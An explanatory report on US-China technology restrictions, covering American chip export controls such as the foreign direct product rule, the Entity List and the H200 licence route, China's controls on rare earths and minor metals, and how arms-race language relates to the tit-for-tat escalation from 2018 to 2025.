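# Technology sanctions and the language of an AI arms race between the United States and China

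## What do the two governments restrict, and what is meant by an AI arms race?

The United States and China each restrict what the other can buy for its technology industries. Since 2018 the American government has limited China's access to advanced computer chips, the machines that make them and, more recently, computing power that Chinese firms rent in other countries. The Chinese government limits exports of metals and magnets that American makers of chips, cars and weapons depend on. Officials on both sides describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest for national power, and many American officials call it an arms race.

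### The chips

Training and running a large AI model takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from a few specialised kinds of chip. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at the same time. A GPU sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so manufacturers package it with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report for the US Congress, covers both among advanced semiconductors, along with certain custom and reprogrammable chips.

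Very few companies can do any one step of the work. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading GPUs but rely on foundries, which manufacture chips to order, to make them. They mainly use the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Foundries need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and they buy the machines for the finest patterns from one Dutch firm, ASML. Japan is the other important foreign source of chipmaking equipment, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, notes in *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). High-bandwidth memory comes mostly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Each step is a chokepoint because so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off.

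The United States shares control of most of these chokepoints with other countries. It consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it requires, according to President Trump's proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). American leverage depends on chip designs, design software, some of the machinery, and the cooperation of allies.

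### The minerals

China's leverage comes from the minerals at the other end of the same supply chain. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements whose most important use is in powerful magnets, which go into electric cars, drones and the F-35 fighter. Gallium and germanium are minor metals needed for high-performance chips and circuits, many of them for military use. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), China was supplying more than 90 percent of American demand for rare earths and more than half for 24 critical minerals.

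Geology explains only part of this. A 1986 Chinese law put all mineral resources under state ownership, and in the 1990s the government added taxes, licences and quotas for mining, refining and export. Chinese producers also sold large volumes abroad at lower prices than their foreign competitors. A country with its own ore may therefore still depend on China to refine it and turn it into magnets.

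This kind of leverage weakens with use, because every cut-off gives other countries a reason to pay for their own mines and refineries. The Carnegie Endowment therefore expects China's advantage to shrink over time, though unevenly. Canada and the United States have fairly clear ways to produce more germanium. Reducing dependence on China for gallium is harder, because China produces nearly all of it and few materials can replace it.

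### An American control, step by step

An export control is a government rule that forbids sending a good, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The legal authority for the American chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It directs the President to control exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, whether the exporter is American or foreign. Under the Act, the government is supposed to use controls only after fully considering the effect on the American economy. Congress also wrote in the Act that controls imposed by one country alone on widely available goods are generally less effective.

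The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes rules under this authority. Its Commerce Control List describes goods by their technical features, and most of these goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American items only under licence. BIS added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

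When a sale needs a licence, the outcome depends largely on the standard of review. Officials almost always refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial", but weigh each application under case-by-case review. Waiting can also be a barrier. In a March 2026 survey by CSIS, 56 percent of semiconductor and information technology companies reported average review times of more than 180 days.

These controls reach a factory in Taiwan only because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends them to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out two tests for AI chips, and the rule covers a chip only if it meets both. First, the chip must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself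 such a product. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to China or another listed country, or that the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in one, wherever the buyer itself may be. A separate de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American inputs, usually 25 percent. In 2024 BIS lowered that threshold for some chipmaking machines, so that a single American chip is enough.

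Nvidia designs its H200 chip in California, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and a Chinese internet company wants to buy it.

1. The chip has never been in the United States. American technology went into making it and the buyer is Chinese, so the foreign direct product rule brings it under American law anyway.
2. Its performance puts it on the control list, so a shipment to China needs a licence.
3. Officials check the buyer against the Entity List and the rules on military users.
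4. The route now matters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an H200 going straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. The same chip leaving from the United States gets case-by-case review, provided that it stays below two limits. Its memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and its "total processing performance" (roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each) must be under 21,000.
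5. Nvidia applies. It must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, that shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
6. If the licence comes through, Nvidia brings the chips into the United States and pays a 25 percent tariff on them. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from the batch. Then the chips leave for China.

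A licence does not guarantee a sale. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, out of 3.4 million that exporters had asked to send, according to records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It is unclear how many arrived. That same week, Deccan Chronicle published *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

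### A Chinese control, step by step

China's legislature passed its Export Control Law in October 2020, and CSIS describes it as modelled heavily on the American system. Like that system, it has lists of controlled goods and restricted foreign organisations, and it claims authority beyond the country's borders (Article 44). Article 48 allows countermeasures against any country that endangers China's security or interests by "abusing" export controls. Regulations that took effect on 1 December 2024 merged several lists of dual-use goods and gave the Ministry of Commerce power to act when a third country lets restricted goods pass through.

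Chinese exporters of gallium have needed a licence from the ministry since the summer of 2023. The requirement did not stop the trade, and the Carnegie Endowment argues that officials used it mainly to learn who was buying and how much. In December 2024 the ministry issued a notice with two clauses. The first bans dual-use exports to American military users. The second generally bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The ministry suspended the second clause in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, but the first remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). For now, an American maker of phone chips can buy Chinese gallium under licence, but an American missile manufacturer cannot.

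The ministry restricts named companies through two lists. Its export control list cuts a foreign firm off from Chinese dual-use goods, and its broader unreliable entity list can bar a firm from trading with China or investing there. Luck and Gray, in *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions*, count 28 American companies that China put on the first list and 17 on the second in the spring of 2025. That October, China also claimed control over foreign products with even trace amounts of Chinese rare earths (Baskaran, 2025, *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). This was China's own de minimis rule, with a far lower threshold than the usual American one. The rule is on hold, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, reported the latest extension in November 2026.

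Luck and Gray compared four episodes between August 2020 and February 2025 and concluded that China's system of export controls grew largely in direct response to American measures, with Chinese controls often following within days. That is a small sample, and most of the evidence is timing. China's export control laws are recent and resemble American ones, but Chinese state control of minerals is decades older than the chip controls, and China had already shown it was willing to use minerals as a weapon when it briefly cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010.

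### Sanctions, tariffs and purchase bans

People often call all of these measures "technology sanctions", but they work in different ways. Strictly, a sanction penalises a named person, company or country by cutting off dealings with it, for instance by freezing its assets or forbidding investment in it. An export control stops goods from leaving a country. A tariff taxes imports, which can still enter if someone pays. Under a purchase ban, a government tells its own agencies or companies not to buy certain goods. China has imposed such bans without announcing them, for example on Australian barley and wine in 2021. It could do the same to American chips, even if Washington had licensed their export.

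The H200 arrangement combines two of these tools, export licences and tariffs, and lawyers are unsure that it is legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids fees in connection with export licences. The government therefore collects its 25 percent as an import tariff, on chips that enter the country only because the licence rule requires testing there. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out arguments on both sides and calls the outcome uncertain. It adds that the companies best placed to sue have little reason to, because they could lose their licences if they won.

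A company on one government list is not necessarily restricted under another. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba both received approval to buy AI chips, although both are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

### Arms races, zero-sum contests and security dilemmas

In an arms race, two rivals each build up their weapons because the other is doing so, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. The term fits AI only loosely, because GPUs are not weapons and many of the companies that buy them run search engines and shopping sites. Those who use the term anyway have an argument, which Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made in January 2026. In *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he linked AI to military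 command, intelligence, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, and added that a lead tends to grow because AI helps to improve AI.

Race framing describes AI development as a contest that one country wins and the other loses. Mast gave a clear example when he said that AI decides whose military is more competitive: "It is that black and white." The framing and an actual race can each exist without the other. Politicians can talk of a race while companies in both countries mostly pursue customers, and two armies could race without talking about it.

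A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. The January 2026 licence rule addresses a small example. When a foundry is running at full capacity, every wafer it processes for a Chinese order displaces one for an American order, so exporters must certify that their China sales take no such capacity from American users. The chip sale itself is not zero-sum, because both Nvidia and the buyer prefer it to no trade. Much of the disagreement between the two camps in Washington is about whether the wider competition is zero-sum or can benefit both countries.

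In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe, and it responds in kind, even if neither wants a conflict. American officials presented the chip controls of October 2022 as a way to slow China's military modernisation. Chinese officials saw them as an attempt to cripple their economy, and sped up work on domestic chips and on export controls of their own. American officials now cite dependence on Chinese minerals as a threat.

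### The claim

A common claim is that US-China technology policy runs in a loop. In this account, one government imposes a restriction and the other answers with a countermeasure, a restriction that it presents as a reply. Each government then writes a more hostile strategy document, an official text that sets out its aims, such as a national plan or a security strategy. It uses that document to justify a new restriction, which starts the loop again.

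The first two links are easy to find. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its chip controls, and the next day China banned gallium and germanium exports to the United States. CSIS calls the later rounds "escalatory spirals". But two governments bargaining for advantage can keep escalating controls whatever their strategy documents say. The claim is true only if the restrictions change the documents and those changes then lead to restrictions that would not have happened otherwise.

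It is harder to show that arms-race language leads to restrictions, as an episode from April 2026 illustrates. On 2 April, members of Congress introduced a bill to limit China's access to chipmaking tools. Almost three weeks later, after a classified briefing, the chairmen of the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs Committees spoke of "America's advantage in the AI Arms Race" and called for closing loopholes in the controls (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). A day after that, the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill with the same aim (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). The language may have helped bring about the restriction, or it may just have been how supporters argued for something they already wanted.

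The language and the policy sometimes conflict. Mast's hearing on 14 January 2026 was titled "Winning the AI Arms Race against the Chinese Communist Party". President Trump signed the chip tariff that same day, and on 15 January BIS opened the licence route that lets the H200 into China.

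## How did the exchange of restrictions begin?

The exchange began with two makers of telecommunications equipment and at first had little to do with AI. ZTE, a Chinese company, admitted to 380 violations of American export rules and settled the case in March 2017. A year later it told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that two of its letters had contained false statements about how it had disciplined 39 employees involved in the violations. On 15 April 2018 BIS activated a suspended penalty that cut ZTE off from American exports. ZTE then agreed to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow, and *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (BIS, 2018) lifted the ban after 89 days.

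On 16 May 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates to the Entity List, with a presumption that applications for licences to export to them would be denied. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites a criminal indictment of Huawei on 13 counts, including charges that it supplied American goods and banking services to Iran without a licence.

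Fifteen days later, China's Ministry of Commerce announced an unreliable entity list for foreign firms that cut off supplies to Chinese companies for non-commercial reasons. An American chipmaker obeying the Huawei order would fit that description. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *China's Unreliable Entity List* (2019) that the list was "widely believed" to be a countermeasure. The ministry did not issue the rules until 19 September 2020, and it had not yet named any companies, according to WilmerHale's *China's MOFCOM Promulgated the Provisions on the Unreliable Entities List* (2020).

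China's Export Control Law followed a month later, but work on it began before either case. The Carnegie Endowment dates the public consultation on the draft to 2017, the year before the ZTE ban. China was therefore already preparing some of what later looked like retaliation.

### The controls of 7 October 2022

Before 2022, American chip controls on China mostly targeted particular users. In 2015, for example, the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, kept building supercomputers with Xeon chips bought through shell companies. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* says Washington gave up trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones when it introduced the October 2022 controls. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is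 meant to make commercial technology available to the army, so the Biden administration restricted sales to everyone in China.

Part of the policy had become public a month early, when Nvidia and AMD disclosed that they could no longer sell their best AI chips in China. Critics pointed out that Chinese chip designers had been unable to compete with Nvidia because they had too few customers, and that the restrictions would now push Nvidia's Chinese customers to them.

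The October rules dealt with this by blocking the alternatives as well. Any foundry in the world that used American technology would need a licence to make advanced AI chips for a Chinese designer. Chinese factories could not buy the American machines needed to make such chips at home, and Chinese toolmakers could not buy American parts to build their own machines. BIS had already used a similar method against HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, forcing it out of the market for several years.

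The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the thresholds in two 2022 documents, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* and *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.

| Target | Threshold in October 2022 |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Processing score of 4,800 or more, and connections to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more |
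| Supercomputers in China | 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Factories making logic chips (processors) | 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, with non-planar transistors |
| Factories making DRAM (working memory) | 18 nanometres half-pitch or finer |
| Factories making NAND (storage) | 128 layers or more |

The processing score works the same way as the "total processing performance" in the H200 rule. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or with 600 trillion 8-bit ones. The rule restricted a chip only if it also met the connection test, because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. It did not cover a powerful chip for a games console, which works alone.

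The controls also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory above these thresholds develop or make chips. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from their makers' engineers, so a factory that owned the machines could still struggle to run them without those engineers. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek and seven national supercomputer centres.

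BIS gave mainly military reasons for the rule. It argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, guide autonomous systems, and model nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. One sentence included among the reasons China's announced intent to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal from the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, though the weapons argument takes up far more of the text.

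CSIS read the purpose more broadly. Earlier American policy had been to stay two generations of chip technology ahead of China, but the new policy, in its view, tried to push Chinese manufacturing below the level it had already reached, "strangling with an intent to kill". The thresholds support that reading, because BIS set them at the level Chinese industry had reached, some way behind the frontier. China's leading foundry, SMIC, had only just begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel, while the world's best factories were making chips at 7 and 5.

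### Acting without agreement

Governments had usually coordinated their export controls. Since 1996 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries, have kept common lists of dual-use goods by consensus, so that a seller in one member country cannot take business that another has turned away. But reaching consensus on a new or revised control takes three years on average, according to CSIS, and Russia, a member, can block any proposal.

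In October 2022 the United States imposed a chip control that BIS called "unilateral" and promised to replace if a multilateral group adopted one. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* describes the change as a major reversal of more than 25 years of trade and technology policy towards China.

China could get around U.S. controls by turning to other suppliers, so Time's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China* urged Washington to bring in its allies. Washington did so partly by pressuring them. BIS claimed authority over ASML's lithography machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

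### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as "small yard, high fence". The government would strictly guard a few technologies that mattered to national security and leave other trade with China alone.

Critics doubted that the "small yard" of restricted technologies would stay small, partly because the controls relied on a fixed threshold. A threshold that covers only the best chips one year covers ordinary ones a few years later. Sellers also have an incentive to design products that fall just below it, and officials must then allow the sales or move the threshold. Concern about military-civil fusion can widen the controls further, since by that reasoning almost any advanced civilian technology in China can count as military. According to CSIS, critics in the United States and allied countries also expected tit-for-tat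 retaliation to widen the controls.

In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo thinks the “yard” of restricted technologies was never small. Sullivan wanted as large a lead over China as possible and treated biotechnology and green technology as security priorities, along with chips and AI. Triolo argues that these priorities covered entire supply chains, and that nobody had weighed the costs of the October 2022 controls against their benefits.

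Supporters of the controls reply that advanced computing could shape future military balances, so limiting China's access is prudent even if it costs American firms a great deal. The Xeon episode also supports their case, because a narrow control had leaked badly, and anyone who thinks the right technologies are restricted will want to close the gaps. But closing a gap often looks the same as restricting more technologies, and the next round did both.

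### The rounds of 2023

China's first new restriction after October 2022 was on purchases from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On 31 March 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, opened a security review of the company. The regulator said the review was meant to protect the supply chain of critical information infrastructure, according to the notice translated in DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China’s Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023). On 21 May it told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. The US Commerce Department responded that the security claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023).

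The Ministry of Commerce turned to minerals on 3 July, when it announced that exporters would need licences for eight gallium items and six germanium items from 1 August, as Deloitte's *China imposes export controls on gallium and germanium related Items* (2023) records. It again cited national security. Later that month the ministry and other agencies announced controls on drones and related items, which did not concern the chip dispute. Mondaq's *Key Changes and Updates to Chinese Export Controls in 2023* lists these controls among the year's changes.

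By then Nvidia had found a gap in the American rule. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could keep selling powerful chips in China, such as the A800, by slowing their connections. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) reports that on 17 October 2023 BIS announced two rules, which took effect a month later. BIS dropped the connection test and judged chips by their processing power and by their processing power per unit of area. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, to make buying through a third country harder, and tightened the controls on chipmaking machines. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the update as closing loopholes in the 2022 controls. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

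Three days after the October announcement, China's Ministry of Commerce said that graphite exports would need licences. Graphite makes up more of the weight of an electric car's lithium-ion battery than any other material. That December, China also banned exports of machinery for making rare earth magnets. The Carnegie Endowment compares the ban to the American controls on chipmaking tools, because keeping the machinery at home protected an industry in which China leads.

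### December 2024

In September 2024 China added antimony, which is used in ammunition and night-vision goggles, to the minerals that need an export licence. The next large round of American restrictions came on 2 December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added foreign direct product rules, tightened the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and also covered high-bandwidth memory.

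On 3 December, the day after the American announcement, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. It was China's first outright ban on exporting such minerals to the United States. Chinese officials probably had the measure ready and were waiting for an occasion to use it, since a day is very little time to draft such a policy and the regulations that gave the ministry the power to impose it had taken effect on 1 December.

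The first effects were modest, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Buyers had been stockpiling since licensing began in 2023, and some minerals probably reached the United States through other countries.

### Which Chinese steps were countermeasures?

The Chinese government rarely presented its steps in these years as responses to American ones. Observers have mostly inferred the connection, with varying amounts of evidence.

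| Chinese step | Last major American step before it | Gap | Evidence that it was a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable entity list, 31 May 2019 | Huawei listing | 15 days | WilmerHale's account; the list targets firms that cut off Chinese customers |
| Micron restriction, 21 May 2023 | October 2022 controls | 7 months | Analysts' inference; Chinese state media denied it |
| Gallium and germanium licences, 3 July 2023 | October 2022 controls | Almost 9 months | A former vice-minister called it one; the ministry denied targeting anyone |
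| Graphite licences, 20 October 2023 | October 2023 update | 3 days | Timing |
| Antimony licences, September 2024 | October 2023 update | 11 months | Little |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, 3 December 2024 | December 2024 package | 1 day | Timing, and a ban that names the United States |

Official and unofficial accounts of the gallium controls differed. A spokeswoman for China's Ministry of Commerce described the licences as normal international practice that "does not target any specific country". Two days after the announcement, Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, told the state newspaper China Daily that this was "just the beginning of China's countermeasures" and that more would follow if the technology restrictions tightened. Analysts quoted by the Taipei Times (2023) counted the controls as China's second countermeasure, after its action against Micron. The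 law firm Mayer Brown was more cautious in *China Imposes New Export Controls on Two Minerals* (2023), noting that the controls named no country but came after several countries had restricted exports to China.

The Global Times article *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* quoted experts who said the ban was an individual case and did not target any country.

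China may have had a legal reason to avoid calling its controls retaliation. It lost a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over its export restrictions in 2014, and Wei defended the gallium licences as a security measure allowed under WTO principles. An openly retaliatory control would be harder to defend on those grounds. The denials are therefore weak evidence against retaliation, and outsiders have to rely heavily on timing. The timing is strong evidence of retaliation for the December 2024 controls, fair for those on graphite and poor for those on antimony.

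There is less evidence that the United States was responding to Chinese restrictions. The October 2023 update followed Nvidia's redesigned chips, and the reasons BIS gave for its major rules concerned China's military and gaps in earlier controls. In these years China was often responding to the United States, while the United States was mostly trying to make its own previous rules work. This pattern is enough to keep restrictions growing on both sides, even without Chinese countermeasures provoking new American restrictions.

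### The yard grows

The Entity List grew even faster than the technical rules. CSIS counts about 10 Chinese companies added per year from 2014 to 2018, about 50 per year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023, and 264 in 2024. The United States therefore added 418 companies in 2023 and 2024, compared with roughly 250 in the previous nine years.

The figures overstate the escalation over technology, because BIS listed many of these companies for helping Russia get around export controls after its invasion of Ukraine. CSIS does not say how many. Those listings may still have made other Chinese manufacturers worry that they would be next. The figures also leave out two other American lists, kept by the Pentagon and the Treasury, each with more than 100 Chinese companies.

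In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued two more rules. The first was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It gave foundries and chip-packaging firms further procedures for checking that they were not making restricted chips for a forbidden customer. The bureau presented the rule as a response to requests from the public.

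The second, the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, while most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying the chips. Chips had been reaching China through third countries, and the caps would limit how many each could pass on. The rule also controlled exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful AI models, but exempted open-weight models.

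Export controls had started with a few Chinese buyers, but the Diffusion Rule would ration chips to countries such as India and Switzerland. It was due to apply from 15 May 2025, almost four months after Biden left office. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, called the expansion "almost comical" in *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025). It supported keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but argued that cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market would do more harm than good.

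## How did the 2025 escalation end in a truce?

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it. By then the United States and China were already imposing new restrictions on each other, starting with tariffs.

### April to August: magnets for chips

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced very high tariffs on imports. Two days later China began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths to any country. One of them, dysprosium, helps magnets stay strong in high heat. The ministry's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) cites national security and non-proliferation and does not mention tariffs, but CSIS treats it as a reply to them. Tariffs kept rising until they reached 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American goods.

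Export controls were extended in the same weeks to Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to meet the October 2023 limits. On 9 April, US officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments that now exceeded demand.

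Negotiators meeting in Geneva in May agreed to lower the tariffs for 90 days. Within days, the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. The theory was that American technology had gone into the chips, so the foreign direct product rule could apply to them even inside China. The department soon softened this to a warning about "risks", according to Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Undermining Trade Talks With Warnings Against Huawei Chips*. China still accused the department of undermining the Geneva agreement.

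Accounts differ on when and how China restricted rare earth shipments. CSIS says China stopped them entirely in mid-May, after the Ascend guidance. A Reuters report in the Oman Observer, *US lifts curbs for chip design software due to trade war truce* (2025), dates the suspension to April and calls it retaliation for the tariffs. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes slow licence approvals, which American officials thought broke the spirit of the Geneva deal. If shipments had already stopped in April, the Ascend guidance at most prolonged the stoppage.

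The United States responded in late May. BIS sent letters restricting sales to China of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for it. Officials also restricted ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended licences for jet engines and nuclear equipment. CSIS sees no clear connection between ethane and national security. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the United States had "escalated to de-escalate", adding restrictions so that China would give way on rare earths.

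This seems to have worked. Fortune (2025) reported that after talks in London in June, China's commerce ministry said it would approve eligible export applications and that the United States would lift a series of restrictions in return. Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had withdrawn the software restriction on 2 July.

Two weeks later the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress there was no "quid pro quo" and cited the H20 control as proof that the administration was tightening the rules. In July he called the same control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025) quotes an interview in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had told China it would resume the sales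 as part of "the magnets deal". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also been lobbying Trump for the sales, so the magnets may not be the whole explanation.

Lutnick also argued that the United States should sell China its "fourth best" chip so that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). Chinese leaders found this insulting, and the authorities told large technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to a Financial Times report summarised by OODA Loop. In August Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell these chips in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries (Bloomberg, 2025, *Bessent Sees Nvidia, AMD China Agreements as a Model for Others*).

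### The affiliates rule

According to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Trump eases China export restrictions to aid trade talks*, the administration spent months encouraging BIS to avoid tough moves on China so as not to endanger the trade talks or a meeting between Trump and Xi. Talks in Madrid in mid-September went well, but on 29 September BIS issued one of its broadest rules yet.

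The Entity List had always applied to a listed company and its branches, but not to its legally separate subsidiaries unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm and keep buying through it until BIS listed that firm. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Their stakes were added together, so if one listed company owned 30 percent of a Singaporean distributor and another owned 25 percent, the distributor came under the same restrictions as its owners. BIS took the 50 percent test from the Treasury, which has long used it for financial sanctions. Exporters had to find out who owned their customers and could be liable even for an honest mistake.

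Nobody knew how many firms the rule would catch. *Hall of Mirrors*, a paper from the Egmont Institute, a Brussels think tank, says Beijing feared the rule could soon affect thousands of companies. BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year. Both could be right, since exporters that expect a refusal may not apply.

The rule's timing puzzled close observers. The newsletter Geopolitechs said Bessent had reportedly promised after Madrid that there would be no new technology restrictions, and asked whether American agencies were working at cross-purposes. Hu Xijin, a hawkish Chinese commentator, called the rule leverage for the next talks. Ren Yi, another well-known Chinese commentator, suspected that lower-level officials had acted on their own and that Trump needed to rein them in. The rule's docket number begins with 250509, which looks like a date, 9 May 2025. If so, BIS had been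 preparing the rule since before the Geneva talks, and it was not a response to anything China did that autumn. The choice to release it in late September may still have been deliberate.

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule about an hour after it was announced and promised "necessary measures". On 8 October the United States added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, and it was about to start charging Chinese ships port fees. China announced its own controls on 9 October.

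### China's October rules and their American model

The ministry published six announcements on 9 October, some of them jointly with the customs authority. They added five more rare earths to the control list, along with the equipment and know-how for processing them. They also extended controls to lithium batteries and synthetic diamonds. The ministry put 14 foreign organisations on its unreliable entity list the same day, including TechInsights, a Canadian firm that had taken apart a Huawei phone in 2023 and found a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor.

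The announcement that caused the most alarm abroad, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), applied to goods made outside China, an approach Chinese officials had clearly learned from the American rules.

| Subject | China's October 2025 rules | American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Content of foreign goods | Listed Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% or more of the product | Usually more than 25% controlled American content; a single American chip for some chipmaking machines |
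| Technology | Listed goods made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology | Foreign direct product rule |
| Ownership | Refusal in principle for listed firms and subsidiaries they own 50% or more of | Affiliates rule |
| Logic chips | Case-by-case review for work on chips of 14 nanometres or smaller | Controls on factories at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer |
| Memory chips | Case-by-case review for work on chips of 256 layers or more | Controls on factories making storage chips of 128 layers or more |
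| People | Licence for Chinese citizens who help foreign rare earth producers | Licence for Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories |

The notice applied the 0.1 percent threshold only to certain magnets, the parts and modules that contain them, and "targets", the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. A magnet module worth $1,000 needed a licence if it contained $1 of Chinese dysprosium. Under the usual American threshold, it would need one only if it contained more than $250 of controlled American content.

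The Chinese rules also reached further into third countries. American chip rules cover sales to China and a few other countries, or to companies based there. Notice 61 covered exports to any country outside China, so a Japanese company selling that module to a German customer would have needed permission from Beijing. The ministry would in principle refuse sales to any foreign military, including those of countries uninvolved in the dispute. The Dutch firm ASML began lobbying for help, according to a person familiar with the company.

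The chip clauses were milder than they looked. Neither was a ban, and the memory threshold was twice the American one of 2022, although the Egmont Institute says that China mirrored the American regime "almost to the letter". The clauses also had a different purpose. While the American thresholds mark what Chinese factories should not be able to make, the Chinese ones covered production that was mostly happening abroad, and would have let the ministry decide one licence at a time which foreign chipmakers got their materials.

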